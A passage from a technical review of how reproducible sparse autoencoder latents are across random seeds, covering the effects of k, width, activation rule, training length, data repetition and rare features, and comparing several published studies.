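The number of latents active per token, k, has the most consistent effect of the settings an analyst controls. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that dictionaries agree less across seeds as k rises. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share of latents from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Explained variance also rose, from 0.86 to 0.90, so an analyst who picks k for the best reconstruction will tend to get less reproducible latents.

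Lim and colleagues saw a much steeper fall on Pythia-70M, where the share of stable latents went from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at 128 and 3.4% at 256. Few of the active latents were stable, so inactive latents were not the main reason. The drop remained when they replaced the 0.7 cutoff with one based on chance similarity at each k. The matched share at k = 256 rose to at most 15%, compared with at least 66% for the two smaller values.

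However, agreement doesn't keep rising as k shrinks. Song and colleagues tried six values from 20 to 640, and agreement on Gemma 2 2B was highest at 80. On Pythia-160M it was highest at 20, the smallest value they tried, so the optimum there may be lower. Their tests on synthetic data suggest why an intermediate k can work best. Each data point combined exactly eight known directions, and dictionaries recovered those directions best at k = 8. Recovery fell gently above 8 and sharply below it, where the dictionary had too few active latents to represent every direction present.

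The evidence on width is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds. According to EleutherAI's post, this is not just an effect of the cosine cutoff. With 131,000 latents, more than 30% still counted as different even when latents counted as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same partner, whatever the cosine similarity.

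Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents at three layers in each of three models. With the wider dictionary, the stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, but the unstable share rose in only five. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9%. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47%, with almost all of the increase between 32,768 and 65,536 latents. That increase looks more like a training failure in the widest runs than a general effect of width, though they do not explain it. Small differences in these data deserve little weight, since they report a stable share of 52% in one table and 45% in another for what seems to be the same GPT-2 setup.

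Width is also confounded with training. With k and the number of tokens fixed, a dictionary four times as wide gives each latent a quarter as many activations on average. At k = 64 and 1 billion tokens, going from about 16,000 latents to 64,000 reduces the average from about 4 million activations per latent to 1 million. Wide dictionaries may agree less across seeds partly because each latent gets less training, and comparing widths at a fixed token count doesn't separate this from an effect of width itself.

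In some models, the unstable share falls with depth. With 16,384 latents, the share in GPT-2 fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. It also fell with depth in Gemma 2 2B, where it was lower overall, but in Pythia-160M it levelled off after layer 7. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in Pythia's early layers, nearly constant overlap through the middle layers, and a drop in the last layer. The site within a layer had no consistent effect. MLP dictionaries overlapped more than residual-stream ones in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

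The evidence that model size by itself reduces agreement is weak. Paulo and Belrose suggest that larger models give less reproducible dictionaries, citing 30% agreement for Llama, but the Llama dictionary was four times as wide as the Pythia one and was trained on different text. At an equal width of 16,384, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a larger share of latents was stable in Gemma 2 2B (56% to 68%, depending on the layer) than in the much smaller GPT-2 (34% to 48%). Lim and colleagues scaled the width with the model and found that 64% of latents were stable in Pythia-70M and 67% in Pythia-160M. Their figure for Pythia-410M was lower, at 56%, but they trained those dictionaries on half as many tokens.

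### Frequent and rare latents

Latents that activate often tend to be more reproducible. In one pair of Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, the mean cosine similarity between matched latents rose with every step up in activation frequency.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
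| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| above 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The mean rises by 0.05 from the third row to the fourth, but the standard deviation within each row is at least 0.16. Many latents that activate thousands of times per million tokens therefore match worse than many that activate a hundred times.

Other studies found a looser relationship between how often a latent activates and how stable it is across seeds. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents activated on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest usually had none, but a significant number of unmatched latents activated more often than the average fully matched one.

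Lim and colleagues tested how well frequency alone separates stable from unstable latents. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable latent from their Pythia-70M dictionaries, the stable one was more frequent about 61% of the time. In GPT-2 small the figure was 49%, no better than chance. A measure of how close a latent is to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary did much better on Pythia-70M, at 82%. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

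These results conflict less than they seem to. Lim and colleagues' minimum activity level is about 76 activations per million tokens, which would remove every latent in the first two rows of the table, where agreement is lowest. Very rare latents are therefore unreliable, but above that level, frequency does little to predict whether a latent will reappear with a different seed.

This is awkward for safety work, where the behaviour of interest may hardly ever occur in ordinary text. Song and colleagues raise a related concern that researchers might discount features for minority groups and low-resource languages because those features are less consistent between runs.

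### ReLU or TopK?

The studies disagree about which selection rule gives more reproducible latents. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, by a wide margin. Song and colleagues found the reverse on both of their models.

| Selection rule | Active latents, GPT-2 | Explained variance, GPT-2 | Stable, GPT-2 | Unstable, GPT-2 | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B |
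|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The GPT-2 columns come from Gerasimov and colleagues and the PW-MCC columns from Song and colleagues.

The difference in metrics can't explain the whole conflict. In the GPT-2 experiment, 81% of ReLU latents had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. The mean best cosine across all latents must therefore be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.54, even if every other match scored zero. One-to-one matching would lower this only slightly. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries for Pythia scored 0.47, so the GPT-2 dictionaries did agree more closely across runs.

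Inactive latents are the best-supported explanation. Training does little to align a latent that never activates with one in another run, but PW-MCC still counts it. Song and colleagues report that the matched cosine similarities of their ReLU dictionaries peaked at zero, which they interpret as a sign of dead latents. They also report that TopK produced fewer dead latents. If 40% of latents were dead and had an average matched cosine similarity of 0.1, while the rest averaged 0.75, PW-MCC would be 0.49, close to what they measured.

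Few of Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU latents can have been dead in this way, because random leftover directions would have shown up as unstable, and only 0.3% of the latents did. Their training adds a loss term that pushes inactive latents to help reconstruct what the active ones missed.

The L1 penalty itself is probably not what made the ReLU dictionaries differ across seeds. Gated SAEs also use an L1 penalty, but they determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. In Song and colleagues' Pythia experiment, they had few dead latents and reached 0.74, well above ordinary ReLU SAEs.

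The choice of settings also favoured TopK in Song and colleagues' comparison. For each rule, they kept the configuration with the highest PW-MCC, without holding sparsity or reconstruction equal. On Pythia, the chosen TopK configuration used k = 20, and small values of k help TopK dictionaries agree. The chosen ReLU configuration used the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. On Gemma, the best ReLU penalty was in the middle of the range and ReLU still came last, so the limited range can't fully explain ReLU's lower scores.

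In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, TopK dictionaries were less reproducible than ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries with nearly equal explained variance, so reconstruction quality does not fully explain the difference. At the same sparsity, ReLU dictionaries reconstruct worse than TopK and might agree more only because they capture less. But a ReLU dictionary with 91 active latents reached an explained variance of 0.856, with 76% of latents stable and 0.6% unstable, while TopK with k = 32 reached 0.862, with 62% stable and 5.3% unstable. JumpReLU and TopK both reached 0.902 in their densest settings, where 60% of JumpReLU latents and 50% of TopK latents were stable.

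Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK does worse because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the scores can swap one active latent for another. That may contribute, but JumpReLU also switches latents on abruptly at a threshold, and it was more stable than TopK on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues point to the fixed number of active latents, since TopK and BatchTopK gave almost identical results. They also think the sparsity penalty in their JumpReLU dictionaries may help.

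The choice of model is also a confounder, whichever of these explanations holds. Both experiments that favoured ReLU used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. In their study, JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, where it was level with BatchTopK. The width and layer also changed, so the rise can't be attributed to the model alone, but it shows that a ranking from one setup may not carry over to another.

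On balance, the data suggest that on GPT-2, when nearly all latents are active and sparsity is similar, ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK ones but reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately. Song and colleagues' result is good evidence that ReLU training can leave much of a dictionary unused, but it does little to show that the active latents are less reproducible. Computing PW-MCC over only the active latents, with sparsity matched, would test this directly.

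### Changing the training text instead

All of these experiments kept the training text fixed and varied only the seed. Informal tests on GPT-2 small suggest that changing the text matters more than changing the seed. With 12,288 latents and k = 16, about 55% of latents had a close match after a change of seed. The share was 29% between dictionaries trained on the Pile and on RedPajama, another large and varied collection, and 6% between dictionaries trained on RedPajama and on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories.

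The Pile and RedPajama dictionaries used the same seed, which should have made them easier to match. Switching from TopK to BatchTopK on the same text left 54% of features matched, about the same as changing the seed. Each number comes from a single pair of dictionaries trained in short runs, so the order of the effects is more reliable than their size.

Some of the gap is expected because a dictionary trained on children's stories has little chance to learn latents for legal citations or program code. That doesn't explain the low overlap between dictionaries trained on two broad collections. A team that tried to reproduce a latent with its own text would therefore probably succeed less often than the seed results would lead it to expect.

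The text used to train dictionaries may also affect how well they agree across seeds. Cho and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that dictionaries agreed more when trained on text the model had generated itself. They argue that text from other sources can be partly unlike anything the model was trained on.

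## Does longer training make separate dictionaries agree?

In nearly every published sweep, dictionaries agree more the longer they train. But agreement takes much longer to level off than reconstruction does, and some latents still fail to reappear after 10 billion tokens. The studies compare either a short run with a long run of the same dictionary, or runs of equal length with different seeds. Only the comparison between seeds measures feature convergence.

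### Short runs against a long one

Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference dictionary of the same width and settings trained on 500 million. For the smaller budgets, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations each time the training buffer refilled. They used activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and tested ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries. In a Matryoshka dictionary, nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the activation.

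The table gives their SAEBench scores for one Gemma BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 latents and k = 80. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | What it measures | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the model still predicts text from the reconstruction | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Sparse probing | how well a single latent identifies a given concept | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
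| One minus absorption | how rarely other latents take over part of a concept from its main latent | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| AutoInterp | detection score of the labels | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing a few latents cures a classifier of a misleading cue | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing one class's latents leaves other classes alone | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
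| RAVEL | whether an edit changes one attribute and spares the rest | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

The run trained on 5 million activations recovers 97.9% of the loss, close to the reference's 98.7%. These percentages make the gap look small, but the run leaves 2.1% of the loss unrecovered, about 60% more than the reference's 1.3%.

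The other rows mostly move up and down without a trend. Sparse probing falls by 0.058 between 25 and 50 million activations, more than the difference between its scores at 5 and 500 million. With one run per setting, much of this movement could be chance.

Ghosh and colleagues ran 48 paired tests on Gemma, comparing the 500-million-activation reference with the smaller budgets on eight metrics for ReLU and BatchTopK. By their p-values, 17 of the 48 tests were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three. Averaged over settings, the reference's AutoInterp score was higher than the 5-million-activation score by 0.020 for ReLU and 0.032 for BatchTopK. Labels therefore improve slightly with more data on average, although the order of the budgets varies from one dictionary to the next.

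Absorption, by contrast, got worse with longer training. For ReLU dictionaries, the score was 0.098 lower at 500 million activations than at 5 million. Spurious correlation removal also got worse in many of the wide dictionaries. Between 5 million and 500 million activations, its score fell from 0.273 to −0.012 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.379 to 0.231 for a JumpReLU dictionary of the same width on Gemma. This may be because a wide dictionary keeps dividing concepts among more latents as it trains, while the test removes only 20 of them. The Matryoshka dictionaries, whose nesting discourages such division, showed no similar decline.

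Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing varied activations by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already picked. This gave better AutoInterp scores than random sampling in 79% of matched comparisons, but worse reconstruction. The gain may come from sparsity rather than variety, since sparser dictionaries tend to score higher on AutoInterp anyway. Among the 500-million ReLU dictionaries with 16,384 latents, the score was 0.712 with about 1,290 active latents and 0.849 with 84. The varied sample also gave a sparser dictionary. At 5 million activations, the BatchTopK dictionary in the table had 80 active latents per token with random sampling but only 51 with the varied sample, whose activations were 29% larger on average.

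### Do the short runs find the same latents?

The benchmark scores suggest that training on 25 or 50 million activations is nearly enough, but matching the latents one by one does not. The table shows the percentage of latents that Ghosh and colleagues counted as shared with the reference dictionary trained on 500 million activations.

| Model | Selection rule | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
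| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

The values in every row are still rising at 50 million activations. Many of the BatchTopK latents that fail the test come close to passing. On Qwen at 50 million activations, 49% of latents pass with a cutoff of 0.5 and 18% with a cutoff of 0.7, so nearly a third of latents score between the two cutoffs.

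The encoder and decoder matchings tend to give a latent the same partner well before it counts as shared. For BatchTopK on Gemma, they agreed on 67% of latents at 5 million activations, when only 2.2% were shared. The average decoder cosine at that point was 0.454, compared with about 0.1 for random directions in a space of that size. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that latents from short runs have recognisable counterparts before their directions line up.

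That conclusion depends on the starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of matched ReLU latents from Gemma, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). Chance would produce far fewer such matches, so the two runs almost certainly started from the same weights, and the other pairs of runs probably did too.

Starting from the same weights could make dictionaries agree early in training even if they had learned nothing in common. If each latent kept a cosine of 0.67 to its starting direction, that alone would account for the average of 0.454. Since the encoder usually starts as a copy of the decoder, both matchings would also tend to pick the latent in the same position. Latents that never activate would also match almost perfectly, because they barely move. This might explain why ReLU dictionaries share so many latents with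 the reference after only 5 million activations.

It also changes the meaning of the rise from 2% to 29%. If a short run starts from the same weights as the reference run and sees a sample of the same text, it resembles an early stage of the reference run, and stopping it later brings it closer to the reference's final state. The rise doesn't show that a run from different starting weights would end up with the same dictionary. The study also doesn't report how many latents two 500-million runs with different seeds would share, so the figures have no ceiling to compare them with. If that ceiling were 40%, a run at 29% would already be most of the way there.

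### How many updates did the short runs make?

Ghosh and colleagues make conflicting statements about their training, so it is unclear whether the small runs made fewer updates than the reference or the same number.

One pass over 5 million activations makes 2,441 updates. The penalty on ReLU dictionaries would still have been increasing at that point, and one set to end at 0.06 would have reached only about 0.029. In the 500-million Gemma runs with 16,384 latents, a penalty of 0.03 left 271 latents active per token and a penalty of 0.06 left 84. The 5-million run with a penalty of 0.06 had 83, so it must have trained under close to the full penalty. Either the team shortened the build-up or the run made more than 2,441 updates.

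If every run made the reference's 244,141 updates with full batches, the smallest run trained on each of its activations about 100 times, and the experiment varied the number of unique activations at a constant training budget. If the team shortened the schedule instead, the small runs had both less data and fewer updates. In either case, the results show that a run with little data can reconstruct well without reproducing the reference's latents, but not whether more passes over the same data would have made its latents match the reference's.

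### Agreement between seeds over the course of training

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the problem of a common start by comparing differently seeded runs of equal length. They varied the training budget of their main GPT-2 setup from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but at a slowing rate.

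Training ten times longer, to 1 billion tokens, lowered the unstable share by less than two percentage points, to 9.8%. The team calls this a plateau. It is hard to tell a true floor from a very slow decline over a single tenfold increase, but the practical consequence is similar. If the share kept falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, it would still be above 6% at 100 billion tokens.

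Lim and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds at six checkpoints, from 50 million to 1 billion tokens. With k = 64 or 128 active latents per token, the share of stable latents rose slowly, then steeply, then more slowly again. At k = 64, 15% of latents were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at 1 billion, counting only latents that activated often enough and matched in either both other runs or neither. Paulo and Belrose had also found that overlap grows with longer training.

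With 256 active latents, the curve stayed near zero up to 1 billion tokens. Nothing in the data suggests that a rise was coming, so an analyst with such a dictionary has no reason to expect that doubling the budget would help. The flat line could in principle still be the slow start of a much later S-curve.

Early stability is also only a rough guide to later stability. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out stable latents from six measurements of a single run. When fitted and tested at 1 billion tokens, it ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. When fitted at 50 million tokens and applied to the dictionary at 1 billion, it did so 70% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. They attribute the drop to changes in which latents are stable. An analyst therefore can't calibrate such a test on an early checkpoint and rely on it later in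 training.

Song and colleagues plotted PW-MCC over training for seven kinds of dictionary on Pythia-160M, and it rose for all of them. BatchTopK started lower than some of the others but improved faster. It overtook Gated SAEs and was still improving when training ended after about 250,000 updates and 500 million tokens. A comparison made halfway through would have ranked some of these methods differently, and the final ranking might also change with more training.

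In their synthetic data, agreement between runs of ReLU dictionaries rose and then fell, which is rare. Recovery of the known directions followed the same course, peaking at 0.72 and then falling to 0.63. Random directions in that eight-dimensional space would score almost as high, so the decline is weak evidence about real models, but it does show that the last checkpoint doesn't always have the highest agreement.

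### Reconstruction settles first

The longest published gap between convergence in reconstruction and convergence across seeds comes from Liu's small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). At that point, the decoder directions of dictionaries trained from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 further epochs. A similar gap appeared in Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters.

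An analyst who stopped training when the loss flattened would have had a dictionary with good reconstruction but no reproducible latents. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation*, also circulated as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same in low-compute dictionaries. Agreement in activations lagged behind decoder agreement in that paper, so stopping when decoder agreement levels off can also be too early.

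A finished run's reconstruction score doesn't show whether separate runs learned the same latents. Li trained eight TopK dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with about 200 million activations each, for a study of how latents in one layer affect those in the next. Six had different initial weights, while the other two shared their initial weights but received the data in different orders. All eight left between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained. Scores that close would be expected whether the runs had learned the same latents or entirely different ones.

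Even the training budget is hard to infer from such a score. A public dictionary for the same layer was trained on about 41 times as many tokens (8.2 billion) but left more unexplained, 12.5% compared with 10.9%. It also had twice the width and half as many active latents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

A rule that stops training once dictionaries agree can stop too early, because agreement can peak and then fall. When Liu reset dead latents during training, the mean best cosine rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without resets, which ended at 0.73. The resets may have caused the early peak, since they often point dead latents at activations the dictionary reconstructs badly, and two runs on the same data may pick many of the same activations. A single early measurement would have suggested far better agreement than the finished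 dictionaries had, so the agreement curve needs to have been flat for some time before training stops.

### Fresh activations or more passes

A longer training run can use new text or repeat old text. Koriagin and colleagues separated the effects of these two options on reconstruction with 96 runs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, all using BatchTopK with k = 32. They trained dictionaries of four widths at three budgets. For each combination, they varied the number of unique activations from 1/128 of the budget, with each activation shown 128 times, to the full budget with no repeats.

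Explained variance rose steeply with the first additional activations, then flattened. The last column of the table below gives the smallest set of unique activations whose score was within 0.005 of the best score at the largest budget.

| Width | Best at 128M | Best at 640M | Best at 1.28B | Unique activations needed at 1.28B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 20M |
| 32K | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 40M |
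| 64K | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 80M |
| 128K | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 160M |

The number of unique activations needed doubles with each doubling of width, at about 1,200 per latent. This figure is approximate because each tested set was twice the size of the one before, and a stricter tolerance often required the next size up. The same plateau appeared in other layers, in three Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU, and on mathematical text and Python code. A team can therefore store far fewer activations. The 16K dictionary reached its plateau with 1/64 of the activations that a run without repeats would use.

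To describe the whole grid, Koriagin and colleagues fitted a scaling law,

$$EV = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{eff}^{-\beta}, \qquad R^*(D) = c\,D^{-\gamma}.$$

$EV$ is explained variance, $D$ is the width and $N_{eff}$ is the effective number of activations introduced earlier, which discounts repeats. The $D$ term is the loss from too few latents, and the $N_{eff}$ term is the loss from too little effective data. The constant $R^*$ sets how many repeats stay useful. The fitted values are $E_\infty = 0.760$, $A = 0.328$, $\alpha = 0.486$, $B = 0.440$, $\beta = 0.477$, $c = 103.3$ and $\gamma = 0.526$. They reproduce the measured scores if $D$ is in thousands of latents and $N_{eff}$ is in millions of activations.

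Take 20 million unique activations shown 64 times each, for a total of 1.28 billion. For the 16K dictionary, $R^*$ is about 24, and the repeated set is worth

$$20 \times \left[1 + 24\left(1 - e^{-63/24}\right)\right] \approx 466 \text{ million}$$

fresh activations. For the 128K dictionary, $R^*$ is only about 8, and the same set is worth about 181 million. The law then puts the loss from limited data at 0.023 for the narrow dictionary and 0.037 for the wide one, compared with 0.015 for either if all 1.28 billion activations were fresh.

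The law fits the 96 scores with a typical error of 0.005, as large as the tolerance used to define the plateau. In six of the twelve combinations of width and budget, it gave a size one step larger than necessary according to the measurements. When the team left the 128K width out of the fit, the law's predictions for that dictionary were also poor at the smaller budgets. The law describes dictionaries whose optimisation is nearly complete, and the 128K dictionary had not reached that stage at those budgets.

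Koriagin and colleagues trained each setting only once, so they didn't measure agreement between seeds. Their plateau shows functional convergence, and it extends to most of the SAEBench scores they checked. AutoInterp needed up to four times as many unique activations as explained variance did to come near its best value. Absorption got worse with more unique activations in the 32K and 64K dictionaries, much as it did with more data in Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU runs. No one has tested at this scale whether a dictionary trained on a small, repeated set has latents as reproducible as those of one trained on fresh text.

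Two results suggest that repeating training data doesn't prevent agreement. In Liu's arithmetic experiment, agreement rose over more than 1,000 passes through the same data. After an interruption at 500 million tokens, Lim and colleagues resumed their Pythia-160M runs from the beginning of the text, so the second half of training repeated the first. Those dictionaries still ended with 67% of their latents stable. Neither study had a matching run on fresh data, so we don't know whether fresh data would have produced more agreement.

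Repeating training data also makes agreement harder to interpret. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds on the same 20 million activations can agree on directions that reflect accidents of that sample. A fair test would use a different sample of text, as well as different initial weights, for each dictionary.

### Being seen is not yet being learned

Unique activations matter most for rare features. For a feature that fires on one token in 10 million, the coverage formula from Koriagin and colleagues gives these chances of missing it entirely, again assuming tokens are independent.

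| Unique activations | Expected instances | Chance of no instance |
|---|---|---|
| 5M | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 25M | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 50M | 5 | 0.007 |
| 500M | 50 | effectively zero |

Ghosh and colleagues compared training budgets of 5 million and 50 million activations. At 5 million, the feature most likely never appears in training. At 50 million it almost certainly does, but only about five times in roughly 24,000 batches.

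A feature that appears only five times in the training sample has little effect on the training loss. An equally large feature that is a hundred times as common adds a hundred times as much to the average reconstruction error, so a dictionary with limited width will tend to use its latents for the more common feature. Training on the same sample again doesn't help, because it repeats the common features just as often. If a latent did form around the five instances, its direction would also reflect whatever else those tokens had in common, so a second run on other text, with five other instances, would probably learn a different direction.

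Song and colleagues' results by activation frequency suggest roughly how often a latent must activate during training to be reproducible. Over 500 million training tokens, latents in the rarest group were each active about 50 to 1,200 times and had a mean cosine of 0.51. The mean cosine was 0.74 for latents active roughly 1,200 to 27,000 times and 0.84 for those active 27,000 to 600,000 times.

A feature that occurs on one token in 10 million would appear only about 50 times in 500 million tokens, which would put it at the very bottom of the rarest group. Reaching 27,000 instances would take 270 billion tokens, several thousand times the 46 million that reduce the chance of missing the feature to 1%. Even that many instances wouldn't guarantee agreement, because rare latents may match badly for reasons other than a shortage of examples. Text chosen to contain the behaviour of interest would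 supply instances much faster than ordinary text.

### When is a dictionary undertrained?

The same number of tokens can involve very different amounts of optimisation, so no single token count defines "undertrained". The table converts several budgets into the number of updates and the average number of times a latent is active during training (tokens × k / width).

| Dictionary | Width | k | Tokens | Updates | Average activations per latent |
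|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, BatchTopK, one pass | 16,384 | 80 | 5M | 2,441 | 24,000 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, BatchTopK, reference | 16,384 | 80 | 500M | 244,141 | 2.4 million |
| Lim and colleagues, first checkpoint | 8,192 | 64 | 50M | 1,526 | 390,000 |
| Lim and colleagues, last checkpoint | 8,192 | 64 | 1B | 30,518 | 7.8 million |
| Song and colleagues, TopK | 16,384 | 20 | 500M | about 250,000 | 610,000 |
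| Gerasimov and colleagues, main runs | 16,384 | 64 | 1B | 122,070 | 3.9 million |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, longest runs | 16,384 | 64 | 10B | 1.2 million | 39 million |

Lim and colleagues' first checkpoint and Song and colleagues' finished TopK dictionary were trained on similar numbers of activations per latent, within a factor of two. The first had few stable latents, while the second reached a PW-MCC of 0.82. The models, metrics and values of k differ, but so does the number of updates, by a factor of about 160. Larger batches mean fewer weight updates for the same number of tokens, so a token count alone can make a dictionary look better trained than it is.

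Wider dictionaries need more training. In Koriagin and colleagues' grid, going from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised explained variance by 0.001 at 16K latents and by 0.009 at 128K, so 640 million was enough for the narrow dictionary's reconstruction but not for the wide one's. Liu found that wider dictionaries also need more training to agree. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries above a certain width at first seemed unable to agree, but with enough training all the widths reached similar multiples of chance-level agreement. Comparing widths at a fixed training budget can therefore make slow training look like a limit on how wide a reproducible dictionary can be.

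On Pythia-70M, far fewer latents were stable at k = 256 than at k = 64, even though the larger k gives the average latent four times as many activations at the same width and budget. Activation counts alone would therefore wrongly predict that raising k makes latents more stable. A dictionary with a badly chosen k can look undertrained at any budget, and more tokens would not necessarily fix it. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, whose guarantee that more data produces matching latents applies only if the loss has a single best dictionary.

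The most direct test of whether dictionaries have finished training is to train two seeds and see whether their agreement is still rising. By that test, Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionary of 16,384 latents had not quite finished after 10 billion tokens, or about 610,000 tokens per latent. Gemma Scope's dictionaries of that width were trained on about 244,000 tokens per latent, and its million-latent dictionaries, which have the most room for rare features, on about 15,000.

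## Why can well-trained dictionaries still disagree?

Two dictionaries can disagree because they were trained on too little data, because training stopped at different local optima, or because several dictionaries are equally good. At a local optimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although a very different dictionary might have a lower loss. More data reliably resolves only the first kind of disagreement, and it doesn't help when several dictionaries tie for the lowest loss.

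### What more data can cure

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the total number of activations grows without limit, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of them ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of them. They make four assumptions in the proof.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs have the same objective | The runs differ in width, loss, preprocessing or the weight given to each kind of activation | No |
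| The loss on the sample approaches the loss over all activations | The sample is too small | Yes |
| Training approaches the best dictionary for its sample | The run stops early or settles in a local optimum | Only if it also brings training closer to the optimum |
| All the best dictionaries have the same latents, apart from their order | Different dictionaries tie | No |

The proof also shows how the causes combine. Let $R^*$ be the lowest possible average loss over all activations, and $R(\hat\theta)$ the average loss of the trained dictionary. Let $a$ be the largest error that any dictionary's sample loss makes as an estimate of its true average loss. Let $\eta$ be the amount by which training missed the lowest loss on its sample. Then

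$$R(\hat\theta) - R^* \le 2a + \eta.$$

Let $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest loss penalty for a dictionary whose directions differ from the best ones by at least $\varepsilon$. Training can end at such a dictionary only if $2a + \eta \ge \Delta(\varepsilon)$. More data shrinks $a$ and better optimisation shrinks $\eta$, but $\Delta$ depends only on the model's activations and the chosen loss. If a different dictionary ties with the best one, $\Delta$ is zero and no budget can guarantee agreement. If there is a near-tie, with a penalty of 0.0001, agreement is guaranteed only once $2a + \eta$ falls below 0.0001, and the theorem gives no rate at which that happens.

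A shortage of data can't by itself explain the disagreement in most seed experiments. Those runs trained on the same activations in the same order, so they were minimizing the same loss function. If a single dictionary minimized that loss and every run reached it, the runs would agree, however small the sample. Scarce data matters indirectly, because a small sample leaves more dictionaries with nearly the lowest loss.

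Local optima are harder to separate from ties, where different dictionaries are equally good. Li's eight Pythia-70M runs all left almost the same share of variance unexplained, so if they stopped at different optima, these were about equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from latents that had reappeared in other runs, then trained it briefly on the ordinary loss. Some latents moved toward directions that other runs rarely find. Ordinary training can thus lead to such directions even from a more reproducible start, which suggests that runs don't reach them only by getting stuck.

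*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* provides the most direct evidence for an optimisation problem. It tests an SAE with a more powerful encoder that refines its coefficients over five steps. On synthetic data, dictionaries from different seeds had a mean matched cosine of 0.999. On Pythia-160M, the same design reconstructed better than an ordinary TopK SAE (error of 0.148 versus 0.166), but its dictionaries agreed slightly less (0.797 versus 0.813). The paper concludes that optimisation is the main remaining barrier for this design. That is plausible, but the synthetic data had a true dictionary by construction, and real activations may not. The same pattern would appear if several different dictionaries fit the real activations equally well.

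### When only one sparse description fits

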